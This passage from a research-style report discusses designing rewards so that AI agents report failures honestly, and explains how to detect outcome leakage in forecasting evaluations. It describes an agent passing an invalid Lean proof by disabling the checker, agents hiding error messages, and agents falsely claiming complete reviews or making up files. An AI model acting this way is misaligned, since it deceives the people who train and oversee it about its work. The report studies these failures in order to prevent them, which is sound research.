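Isolation also fails when the submission changes how the scoring program works. In one case, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose software checks proofs. It submitted an invalid proof along with a setting that disabled Lean's final check. The scoring program ran in a separate environment and rebuilt the whole project, but it used the agent's setting and gave full reward. Banning that setting would fix this case, but a more general defence is to take only the proof from the agent and take every setting that affects the check from the trainer's copy.

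## Getting the model to report a bad result early

With secure measurement, the trainer eventually learns whether the work succeeded, but the agent may know much sooner. A coding agent that has seen its patch crash could report it at once. The trainer could then stop the run to save compute, return to an earlier version of the code, or hand the problem to a person. After release, an early report also keeps users from building on broken work.

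An outcome reward gives the agent no reason to report the crash, and sometimes gives it a reason to stay silent. Suppose the patch still has a 20% chance of passing the hidden tests, perhaps because none of them covers the case that crashed. If the agent submits it without comment, its expected reward is 0.2. If it reports the crash and the trainer stops the job with a reward of 0, the agent loses that 0.2.

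### Levitt and Snyder's model of early warning

Employers have the same problem with their staff. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, model it in six steps:

1. An employer (the principal) announces a wage for each possible result.
2. A worker (the agent) chooses high or low effort, which the principal can't see.
3. The agent privately learns the project's chance of success, x, which tends to be higher after high effort.
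4. The agent reports x, truthfully or not.
5. The principal cancels the project or lets it run.
6. If the project runs, both learn whether it succeeded. The principal then pays the wage.

If the principal never cancels the project, she doesn't have to pay extra for honest reports. She pays the same bonus for success whatever the agent reported, so the agent gains nothing by lying. She can still act on a report if her action doesn't affect the outcome, for example by licensing another technology as a backup while the project continues.

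Cancelling a project is different because nobody learns whether it would have succeeded, so the principal loses her only evidence of the agent's effort. The agent also loses its remaining chance of a bonus, so the principal has to pay it to report bad news. In the best contract with a fixed cancellation rule, she cancels whenever x is below a cutoff z, and then pays the agent z times the success bonus. This payment weakens the incentive to work, because an agent also receives it when its own carelessness caused the poor prospects. The principal therefore does best to let some projects continue even though she expects them to lose money.

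### A worked example

Suppose good and bad signals are equally likely. After a good signal, a diligent agent succeeds 90% of the time and a careless one 70%. After a bad signal, the diligent agent succeeds 20% of the time and the careless one never does. The agent receives a bonus B for success.

If every job runs to the end, the diligent agent earns ½(0.9B + 0.2B) = 0.55B on average and the careless one earns ½(0.7B) = 0.35B, so diligence adds 0.20B.

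If a bad report ends the job, a diligent agent with a bad signal gives up an expected 0.2B by reporting it, so the principal must pay at least that much for the report. The careless agent collects the same 0.2B for a job that had no chance of success. The diligent agent's expected pay is now 0.55B and the careless agent's is 0.45B, so diligence raises expected pay by only 0.10B.

Levitt and Snyder's formula gives the same result. If diligence costs the agent k, the smallest bonus that makes it worthwhile is

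B = k / (E_H[max(x, z)] − E_L[max(x, z)]),

where E_H and E_L are averages for diligent and careless agents. Without cancellation, z is 0 and the denominator is 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.20. With z at 0.2, it is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. The bonus therefore rises from 5k to 10k, and a diligent agent's expected pay from 2.75k to 5.5k.

In a footnote, Levitt and Snyder describe how random checks can recover almost all of this loss. The principal lets a small share of projects continue despite a bad report and pays a large bonus if one succeeds. If she continues one in ten and pays 10B for success, a bad report earns a diligent agent an average of 0.1 × 0.2 × 10B = 0.2B and a careless agent nothing. Diligence is again worth 0.2B, even though she stops nine in ten of these projects.

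### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

In Levitt and Snyder's model, the agent can't hide the final result. A software agent sometimes can. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study training on human feedback when the evaluator sees only part of what happened, such as a log, and has to guess the rest. Training then favours whatever looks best to the evaluator. They call the resulting behaviour *deceptive inflation* if it meets two conditions, both relative to the behaviour that is truly best:

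- On average, the evaluator overestimates its value by more.
- It looks better to the evaluator.

In the paper's example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. The driver alone is worth 1 point, both together are worth 11, and a failed CUDA installation brings the total to −4. The agent can also suppress error messages, which the evaluator dislikes, so we can assume a hidden failure is worth −5.

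If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it (worth 1) or hid a failure (worth −5). An evaluator who considers these equally likely values the attempt at ½(1) + ½(−5) = −2. A visible failure gets −4, so training favours hiding errors.

If the installation succeeds half the time, hiding errors appears to the evaluator to be worth 4.5 points on average, compared with 3.5 for showing them. The true value of hiding them is 3, so the evaluator overestimates it by 1.5, and both conditions hold. If hiding a failure loses r extra points, training favours hiding whenever the evaluator assigns a probability below 5/(5 + r) that a silent log hides a failure. With r = 1, this threshold is about 83%. In small simulations, the agent's behaviour switched exactly at this threshold.

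Lang and colleagues also prove that if the behaviour that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best, the trained agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Overjustification means that the agent does worse work to prove that it is working, for example by filling the log with details nobody wants. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

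The theorem concerns human feedback, but a similar problem arises with a test program, which scores work as if every fault it doesn't check for were absent, just as an unsuspecting human evaluator would. The agent doesn't need to intend any deception, because trial and error is enough to produce the behaviour. Scott Emmons, a co-author, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the definition deliberately leaves out the agent's mental processes.

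### How often agents overstate their work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit. All the files fitted within each model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it, yet in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent missed at least one file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either falsely claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Runs with a false claim missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for runs that covered every file.

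These jobs were long and demanding by design, so the rates may not apply to ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions with developers and found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 such claims, which agents had admitted when users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the task.

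Telling agents to be honest may not help much. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools. The agents typically guessed results or made up files without reporting it, and changing the prompt reduced this only slightly.

Some agents overstate their work because they don't know it has failed. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on business software. The software reported errors in the agent's code but rarely flagged poor choices or broken company rules. The agent almost always reported success and was unaware of its mistakes. Rewarding an agent for admitting failure can't produce an early warning in these cases, because the agent first has to check its work well enough to notice the failure.

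### What happens when admissions earn nothing

Training on outcomes alone can make a model either more or less likely to admit failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small Qwen model on puzzles that required combining four numbers to reach a target. The model had first learned from examples to admit failure, and did so in 68% of failed attempts. The researchers then rewarded only correct solutions. Across 20 training runs, the final admission rate ranged from 26% to 90%, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%. Half the runs ended above the original admission rate and half below it.

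The admission rate ranged from 19% to 85% when the researchers split the same batches in different ways, which changes only the rounding errors. They think the reward barely constrains whether the model admits failure, so the behaviour drifts. The model's use of a polite phrase varied just as widely between runs when there was no rule for when to use it, but became almost perfectly consistent when they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt.

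GRPO somewhat discourages admissions. When one of four attempts succeeds, any admission in the three failed attempts gets the same advantage of −0.25 as the rest of the attempt. In three pairs of runs, exempting the admission from this penalty raised the admission rate by an average of 19 percentage points. Larger experiments didn't show that the exemption made runs more consistent.

Feng and colleagues had more success with a penalty for drifting from the original model on failed attempts. In the small model, it cut the standard deviation of the admission rate from 0.189 to 0.089, but the model solved fewer puzzles. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it halved the share of failures presented as successes, from 27% to 14%, and the model solved slightly more puzzles. The penalty preserves the original model's behavior, so it only helps if that model already admits its failures.

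### Paying for admissions

A trainer can also reward admissions directly. Suppose an admitted failure earns 0.2. If all four attempts fail and one admits it, that attempt gets an advantage of +0.15 and the others get −0.05. Without this reward, the model would learn nothing from the group. But if the model has only a 15% chance of solving a task, it now does better to give up immediately and say so.

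OpenAI avoided part of this problem by training on impossible tasks. According to Smyth and colleagues, it did this in response to false claims by its o3 model, and it rewarded honest admissions of failure. They tested three later OpenAI models from the GPT-5.6 family. The models falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of the runs where they hadn't finished it. Including reports that didn't mention the gap, 93.6% of the reports from these runs were misleading. This suggests that false reporting persisted, but it doesn't measure the training's effect, because there was no model without this training for comparison and the reviews were possible to complete.

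The reward for an admission should depend on evidence that it is true. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) describes a small model that scored 0 on all three attempts at a task. The model admitted in two of its reports that it had failed, and a tamper-evident record of the tests confirmed this. A trainer who saw only the scores couldn't have told this honest model from one that had cheated and been caught.

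Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, calculated how large a reward a trainer must give for a bad result that it can check. Their models examined short programs and earned b for calling a program correct, without any check. They earned r for calling it buggy, but only if they supplied an input that made the program fail. If a model finds such an input with probability p, reporting the bug should be the better choice when pr is greater than b. For one model p was 0.735, so with b = 1 the reward r had to exceed 1.36.

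Tests of this rule covered seven settings, including logic problems and school mathematics. Honest answers never collapsed when pr/b was above 1, and in six settings they collapsed when the ratio was low enough. On logic problems, the collapsed models' internal activity still distinguished true answers from false ones, so the models still represented the difference but had stopped reporting it.

Checking the evidence also worked better than giving the same average reward without checking. Below the threshold, the researchers compared nine runs that rewarded only valid evidence with nine that gave rewards at random, at the model's original success rate. Five of the checked runs stayed honest and two ended in between, while all nine random ones collapsed. With checking, the model could increase its reward by getting better at finding evidence.

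If the reward for reporting a bad result is too large, the model reports faults that aren't there. When pr/b was 2, two code models still called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, about as often as before training. When it was 3, they did so only 45% and 52% of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov explain that updates from buggy programs also push the model towards calling other programs buggy. They suggest starting with a large reward and reducing it once the model finds evidence more reliably. In one test, this kept models at least 67% honest, while models trained at the same final ratio from the start fell to 4–15% before partly recovering.

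### Scoring the report and the result separately

An agent can describe a failure accurately or a success inaccurately, as Yang and colleagues point out, so the trainer can give each its own score. Suppose the model states the probability q that its patch will pass, and y is 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The trainer could give a reward of

y − λ(q − y)²,

where λ sets the weight of the report. An honest agent whose patch has a chance x of passing expects x − λx(1 − x).

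Too much weight on the report would reward sabotage. With λ = 2 and x = 0.2, the expected reward is −0.12, so the agent would do better by breaking the patch and predicting certain failure, for a reward of 0. If λ is at most 1, improving the patch never lowers the expected reward. With λ = 1, the expected reward is x², and diligence in the earlier example raises it by ½(0.81 + 0.04) − ½(0.49 + 0) = 0.18. The table compares the designs with B = 1.

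| After a bad report | Value of diligence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The job continues and the report earns nothing | 0.20 | No reward for reporting |
| The job stops and the agent gets 0.2 | 0.10 | Careless agents get paid too |
| One job in ten continues, and success pays 10 | 0.20 | Rare, large rewards make training noisy |
| The job continues and the trainer scores the stated probability | 0.18 | Saves no compute |

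None of these designs catches a fault that the hidden tests miss. For those, the trainer can correct the reward later or make spot checks. Suppose a silent failure passes the tests and earns 1, while admitting it would have earned 0.2. If the trainer discovers the fault with probability d and changes the reward to −F, admitting it is better when

F > (0.8 − d)/d.

If the trainer discovers half of such faults, F must exceed 0.6. If it discovers a tenth, F must exceed 7.

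Late corrections, like the provisional rewards used for slow labels, can draw on faults that users find. But they reach a later version of the model, and they miss faults that nobody notices. Spot checks can be finished before the next update, and can compare the report with the agent's recorded actions, such as which files it opened. For claims that need more judgement, Yang and colleagues built a detector with 93% accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports. As with BenchShield, a model trained against the detector might learn to evade it.

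### Where a model differs from an employee

Levitt and Snyder's employer has to pay for early warning and can't pay less than a minimum wage. A trainer can double every reward without spending more, and can make rewards negative. But multiplying every reward by the same amount, or adding a constant, doesn't remove the trade-off. If bad reports stop the job, diligence is still worth half as much as it would be otherwise. This makes diligent and careless rollouts harder to tell apart, and in the example the trainer needs nearly three times as many rollouts to distinguish them equally reliably.

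A model learns from the rewards its own rollouts earn, so rewarding it for admitting failure has no effect if it never does so in a rollout. In coding experiments, Feng and colleagues found that rewarding admissions directly could make them more frequent while the model still made some, but couldn't bring them back once they had disappeared. The trainer would first have to teach the model to admit failure again, for example by training it on written admissions.

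Employees may also delay bad news to keep their jobs. *When and How to Reward Bad News* (Kuvalekar and Ravi, 2018) studies an agent that draws a wage while it looks for proof that a project will succeed or fail. If the payment for bad news is worth less than the continuing wage, the agent puts off looking for it. The employer therefore does best to pay either nothing for bad news or as much as for good news. A model that receives one reward per task gets no wage for continuing, so a smaller reward for bad news may be enough, unless the trainer also rewards each step.

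A trainer can also copy the work, which an employer usually can't. When a coding agent reports a failure, the trainer can save a copy of the project, run the hidden tests on it, and let someone repair the original. The repair then doesn't destroy evidence of the agent's work, so the trainer can act on the report without weakening the reward for effort. This takes little compute when the patch is finished and only the tests remain. If the agent still has hours of work left, the trainer has to let a copy of the agent finish the job to find out whether it would have succeeded, which uses the compute that stopping early would have saved. The trainer could do this for a random one in ten of the jobs it stops.

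## Checking whether the model predicted or looked up the answer

A forecast of 95% looks the same whether the model worked it out, found the answer through a leak or remembered it from pretraining. A reviewer therefore needs more evidence than the trained forecaster's average score. Reviewers usually compare the model's scores on events that settled before its knowledge cutoff with its scores on later events. If the model does much better on the earlier events, they suspect that it remembers the outcomes.

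### Honest models fail the usual check

In their study of tests on past events, Zhang and Stadie ran this check on five flagship models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models couldn't have memorised the answers, because every question settled at least 30 days after the model's cutoff. Zhang and Stadie measured how much lower each forecast's Brier penalty was than the crowd's, then compared this lead between the earlier and later halves of each model's questions. Four of the five models had a significantly larger lead on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061.

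Their explanation is that a model has the most knowledge about the period near its cutoff, and that this knowledge becomes outdated afterward. When they tested all five models on the same short period, March to July 2026, none of the gaps was significant. The gap for GPT-5.5 fell from 0.061 to 0.008.

Zhang and Stadie also take this as a sign that the developers' stated cutoffs are accurate. This is weak evidence, because the shared period leaves out the questions closest to the older models' cutoffs, where any text collected after those cutoffs would help most. Memory could therefore still explain part of the original gaps.

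### Why more scores don't settle it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's average Brier penalty is 0.155 before its cutoff and 0.205 after it. Two explanations fit the same forecasts and outcomes. The model may have no memory of the outcomes but know more about the earlier period. Or its penalty without remembered outcomes may be 0.205 in both periods, and remembering them lowered the first figure by 0.050.

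Zhang and Stadie prove this. Let m be the observed penalty before the cutoff and m₀ the penalty the model would have had without remembered outcomes. The effect of the leak is m₀ − m, but we can estimate only m from the scores. Any m₀ between m and 1 fits the data, so in the example the effect could be anywhere from 0 to 0.845. Scoring more questions makes the estimate of m more precise but doesn't narrow this range.

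An honest penalty close to 1 is unrealistic. But even if the reviewer assumes the model would have done no worse than answering 50% every time, the range is still 0 to 0.095, wide enough to cover most of the training gains described earlier. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out a leak either, because the leak could have hidden the difference if the earlier questions were harder.

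### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Knowledge goes stale gradually, but memory of outcomes should stop abruptly at the cutoff. The first of Zhang and Stadie's two estimators uses this difference. Here are invented monthly penalties for a model with a cutoff of 1 June:

| March | April | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.150 | 0.155 | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.205 | 0.210 |

The average penalties before and after the cutoff differ by 0.050. Within each period, the penalty rises by 0.005 a month. Extending both trends to 1 June gives 0.1625 using the data from before the cutoff and 0.1975 using the data from after it, a jump of 0.035. The remaining 0.015 of the difference comes from three months of ageing at 0.005 a month.

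The method assumes that the cutoff date is right and that nothing else changes abruptly then. If the source of the questions changed on that date, it would create a false jump. A real leak can also produce too small a jump if developers collected few reports about the last weeks before the cutoff, or if some later outcomes were nearly certain beforehand, such as an election with decisive polls. The jump also measures only the leak's effect near the cutoff, which may differ from its effect on events a year earlier.

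If a model was trained on outcomes, its pretraining cutoff may be the wrong date at which to look for a jump. If its rewards used outcomes up to September, the model could have learned those too. A leaky search tool is a bigger problem because it can find answers on both sides of the cutoff, so it may not produce a jump at all. Zhang and Stadie exclude both cases by assuming that the model has no search tools and no later training.

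### Comparing with a clean model

The second estimator uses a control model that can't have memorised any outcome in the test period. With invented numbers again:

| | Penalty before the cutoff | Penalty after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under review | 0.155 | 0.205 | +0.050 |
| Clean control | 0.200 | 0.215 | +0.015 |

The control's penalty changes only because its knowledge ages and the questions differ. Subtracting that change from the model's leaves 0.035 as the effect of the leak, so the model's corrected penalty before the cutoff is 0.190. The correction works even if the control is worse overall, as it is here, but it assumes that without leaks both models' penalties would change by the same amount.

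A weak control often fails this condition. If it knew so little about either period that its penalty stayed at 0.240, the estimate would be 0.050, and the reviewer would mistake ageing for leakage. Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this with a Qwen model, whose estimated leakage was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, though neither figure was significant. A control whose knowledge ages faster than the model's lowers the estimate and can hide a leak. Reviewers can partly test for either mismatch by checking whether the two penalties move in parallel on later questions that neither model could have memorised.

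The original model is a useful control for judging a gain from training, even if it is imperfect. Suppose training improves the Brier score by 0.060 on questions from before the pretraining cutoff but only 0.020 on questions from after the last training outcome. If training improved the model's ability to forecast without remembering outcomes equally in both periods, the extra 0.040 on the earlier questions came from relying more on memory.

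### Tests with planted leaks

Zhang and Stadie also tested the estimators on their twin models, only one of which had trained on documents that stated the outcomes. At the artificial cutoff, that model showed a jump of 0.052, while the other showed a jump of 0.012, which wasn't significant. The model trained on the outcomes showed no jump at a date 120 days earlier, where none should appear.

The usual check also worked here, giving gaps of 0.053 and 0.001. So the experiment shows that the jump method can find a planted leak, but not that it works better than the usual check when a model's knowledge is becoming outdated.

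The jump was about twice the true effect, which averaged 0.024 per question. Of the planted outcomes, 83% were "no", and the leaky model shifted its predictions towards "no" on all questions. This did little harm before the cutoff, when most answers were "no", but raised its penalty by 0.028 afterwards, when more answers were "yes". A jump can therefore reveal a leak but overstate how much the model gained from memory.

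The clearest results on real models came from a coding benchmark with dated problems, where contamination was already documented. After adjusting for changes in difficulty, Zhang and Stadie found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solve rates 9 to 10 percentage points higher on problems dated just before their own cutoffs than on those dated just after. They found no significant jump at the other dates they tried.

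In forecasting, they found one jump, of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, when they compared its forecasts with those that earlier OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known. The estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and jumps of up to 0.048 appeared at dates that were not cutoffs. With other companies' models as controls, the jump was 0.034 and not significant, but those models may have remembered some of the same outcomes. The results are reasonable evidence of a leak but don't reliably show its size.

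With GPT-5 as the control, none of five other models showed significant leakage. But these tests could reliably detect only effects larger than 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model. Turtel and colleagues' gain from training was 0.045 on their generated questions, so a test of this size could miss a leak that accounted for all of it.

### Putting a ceiling on a known leak

If a reviewer knows how many questions leaked, simple arithmetic may show that the leak was too small to matter. Levy trained models to match market prices, and they beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 0.2 to 0.3 on average. Four of the 512 news summaries in that experiment gave away the price or something close to it. The reward was a version of the log score, with a floor of −5 and a maximum of 0. A leak could therefore change the reward on one question by at most 5, and the average by at most

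5 × 4/512 ≈ 0.039.

That is too little to explain the gap, and Claude had read the same summaries. But Levy computed the reported scores from only the last 128 questions. If all four leaks were among them, the ceiling is 5 × 4/128 ≈ 0.156, much closer to 0.2 but still below it.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer found every leak, and it covers only the scores on the leaked questions. If the model learned to copy prices during training, that could affect its answers to other questions.

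Leaks can raise the average score by at most the share of leaked questions multiplied by the range of the reward. The Brier score has a range of 1, so leaks on 4.5% of the test questions could explain a gain of at most 0.045. If leaks are as common as El Lahib and colleagues found with Google's date filter, this ceiling is too high to be useful, and the reviewer has to remove the leaked questions or close the leak and test again.

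### Planting markers in future data

A trainer can look for leaks before the model is finished. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) describes putting a recognisable false value into a future price record and checking that it never appears in the model's input. *CLQT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage investments, similarly uses invented documents with unique identifiers.

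For the dividend question, the trainer could add a page dated Wednesday that reports a dividend and contains a made-up word, then run the question with Monday's cutoff. If the word appears in anything the model receives, the date filter has failed. If it doesn't appear, the search tool may have ranked the page too low, so the trainer should also give a copy of the page a date before the cutoff and check that the model receives it.

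Markers can't detect whether the model used memory, clues in the question or real pages with the wrong date. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also warns that some data sources revise past values. A query for last year's figures can therefore return corrections made after the cutoff, which a marker with a future date won't reveal.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, uses a broader test that picks a day in a recorded run, replaces every later price and headline with random ones, and replays the agent's recorded replies. Everything the agent saw up to that day must stay identical. The test needs no new calls to the model.

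Wang tried the test on 48 planted leaks, including one that put the next day's return in the prompt. The agents traded every fifth day. The test caught all 48 leaks when it used days on which the agents traded, but missed 12 when it used days at fixed points in the period, because some leaks lasted only a day and affected only what the agent saw on a day it traded. For a forecaster, the equivalent is to change the data immediately after each question's cutoff.

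A clean result applies only to the data and dates tested. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) found that a similar comparison of two runs missed 18 of 33 planted leaks. A program that checked the code by tracing when each piece of data became available missed none, but it also rejected some harmless code. Neither method can detect what a model remembers from pretraining.

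### Reviewing rollouts

Reviewers can use rollouts to see what information the model used, since marker tests only show what could reach it. Zheng and colleagues describe two runs on a task that required matching telecom records. One agent worked from the supplied data and the other downloaded the hidden answers, but both got full reward. The reviewer needs the computer's logs as well as the agent's transcript to tell such runs apart, as in coding audits.

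Even a complete search of the commands can miss a leak in code that the agent wrote. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for financial research, searched every command in 28 runs. It examined 107 records that mentioned test dates or scoring settings and found no command that read market data from the test period. A separate check of the agents' trading code found 210 candidate programs that used a day's closing price before it was known.

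Reviewing rollouts also can't reliably show whether the model remembered the outcome, because a remembered outcome may affect the prediction without appearing in the rollout, and even a partial memory can produce most of the possible improvement in Brier score.

### Opening and closing a suspect source

A reviewer can measure how much a source contributes by running the same model on the same questions with and without access to it. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to predict the closing value of Japan's Nikkei 225 share index on 23 January 2026. Without a leak filter, the agent found the exact figure, 53,846.87. With the filter, its searches returned only older or unrelated material, so it had to forecast.

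In a sample of pages, the filter blocked every leak, but about a quarter of the pages it blocked were harmless. A lower score with the source closed may therefore be partly due to the loss of legitimate evidence. The reviewer can estimate this effect by removing a similar number of harmless pages in a third run.

Wang found that a timing leak accounted for all of the profit from a simple trading rule, which bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the program matched headlines to prices by date alone, which let it trade on evening news at that afternoon's price. It lost 0.067% per trade when it had to wait until a headline was out and trade at the next market opening.

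This method measures only the effect of sources the reviewer thinks to close. It also doesn't undo what the model learned while a source was open. That would require training a second model with the source closed throughout. The reviewer should also repeat both conditions several times, because in Wang's experiments, two runs of the same model with different random seeds differed in return by an average of 5.2 percentage points.

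### Testing on events that are still open

Zhang and Stadie recommend testing on future events whenever the reviewer can wait for the outcomes, because no model can have memorised them. This test catches any gain that depended on knowing past answers, even if nobody has identified the leak. It doesn't show whether the model reasoned better or copied a market price, so the reviewer should hide prices or compare the forecasts with them.

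The events must still be undecided when the model predicts them. *OracleProto* (2026) describes a question about a race in Monaco where a race report was public before the question's recorded resolution date. As in live training, a final search for the answers would catch some of these cases.

As Wang points out, a live test can't be repeated, because a model released next year can't forecast this year's events. The reviewer should therefore run the original and trained models at the same time, with the same tools.

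The test also needs enough questions to detect a gain. Suppose the difference between the two models' Brier penalties has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, an invented but plausible figure. The average difference over n independent questions then has a standard error of 0.2/√n. A gain must be about 2.8 standard errors for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so detecting a gain of 0.045 takes about 155 questions, and a gain of 0.02 takes about 784. The reviewer would need more questions if some were about the same election or the same day's markets, because those aren't independent.

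### A procedure for an outside reviewer

1. **Dates.** Ask for the model's release date, the date of the last outcome used in training, and the cutoff, settlement time and label time of every test question. The claimed gain is void if it appears only on questions that settled before the model's release or the last training outcome.
2. **The original model's forecasts.** These should use the same questions, tools, prompts and number of attempts. The gain from training is void if the original model does equally well under those conditions.
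3. **Complete test rollouts.** Ask for every page the tools returned and the computer's logs. Remove questions on which either model received the answer, then score both models again. The gain is void if it disappears.
4. **Marker tests.** Ask for the results, including proof that the model could receive a marker dated before the cutoff. If a future marker got through, estimate how many questions the same fault affected and calculate the ceiling. If the ceiling is as large as the gain, treat the gain as unproven until the trainer fixes the fault and repeats the test.
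5. **Runs with suspect sources closed.** The gain is void if it disappears when a leaking source is closed but survives the removal of a similar amount of harmless material.
6. **Forecasts on open events.** Ask for forecasts from both models, stored before the outcomes were known. A claim of better forecasting is void if the gain is missing from a test large enough to detect it. If the test was too small, the claim remains unproven.

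A gap between scores before and after the cutoff shouldn't invalidate a gain by itself, because models that don't look up the answer show one too. But it is a reason to require the sixth step.
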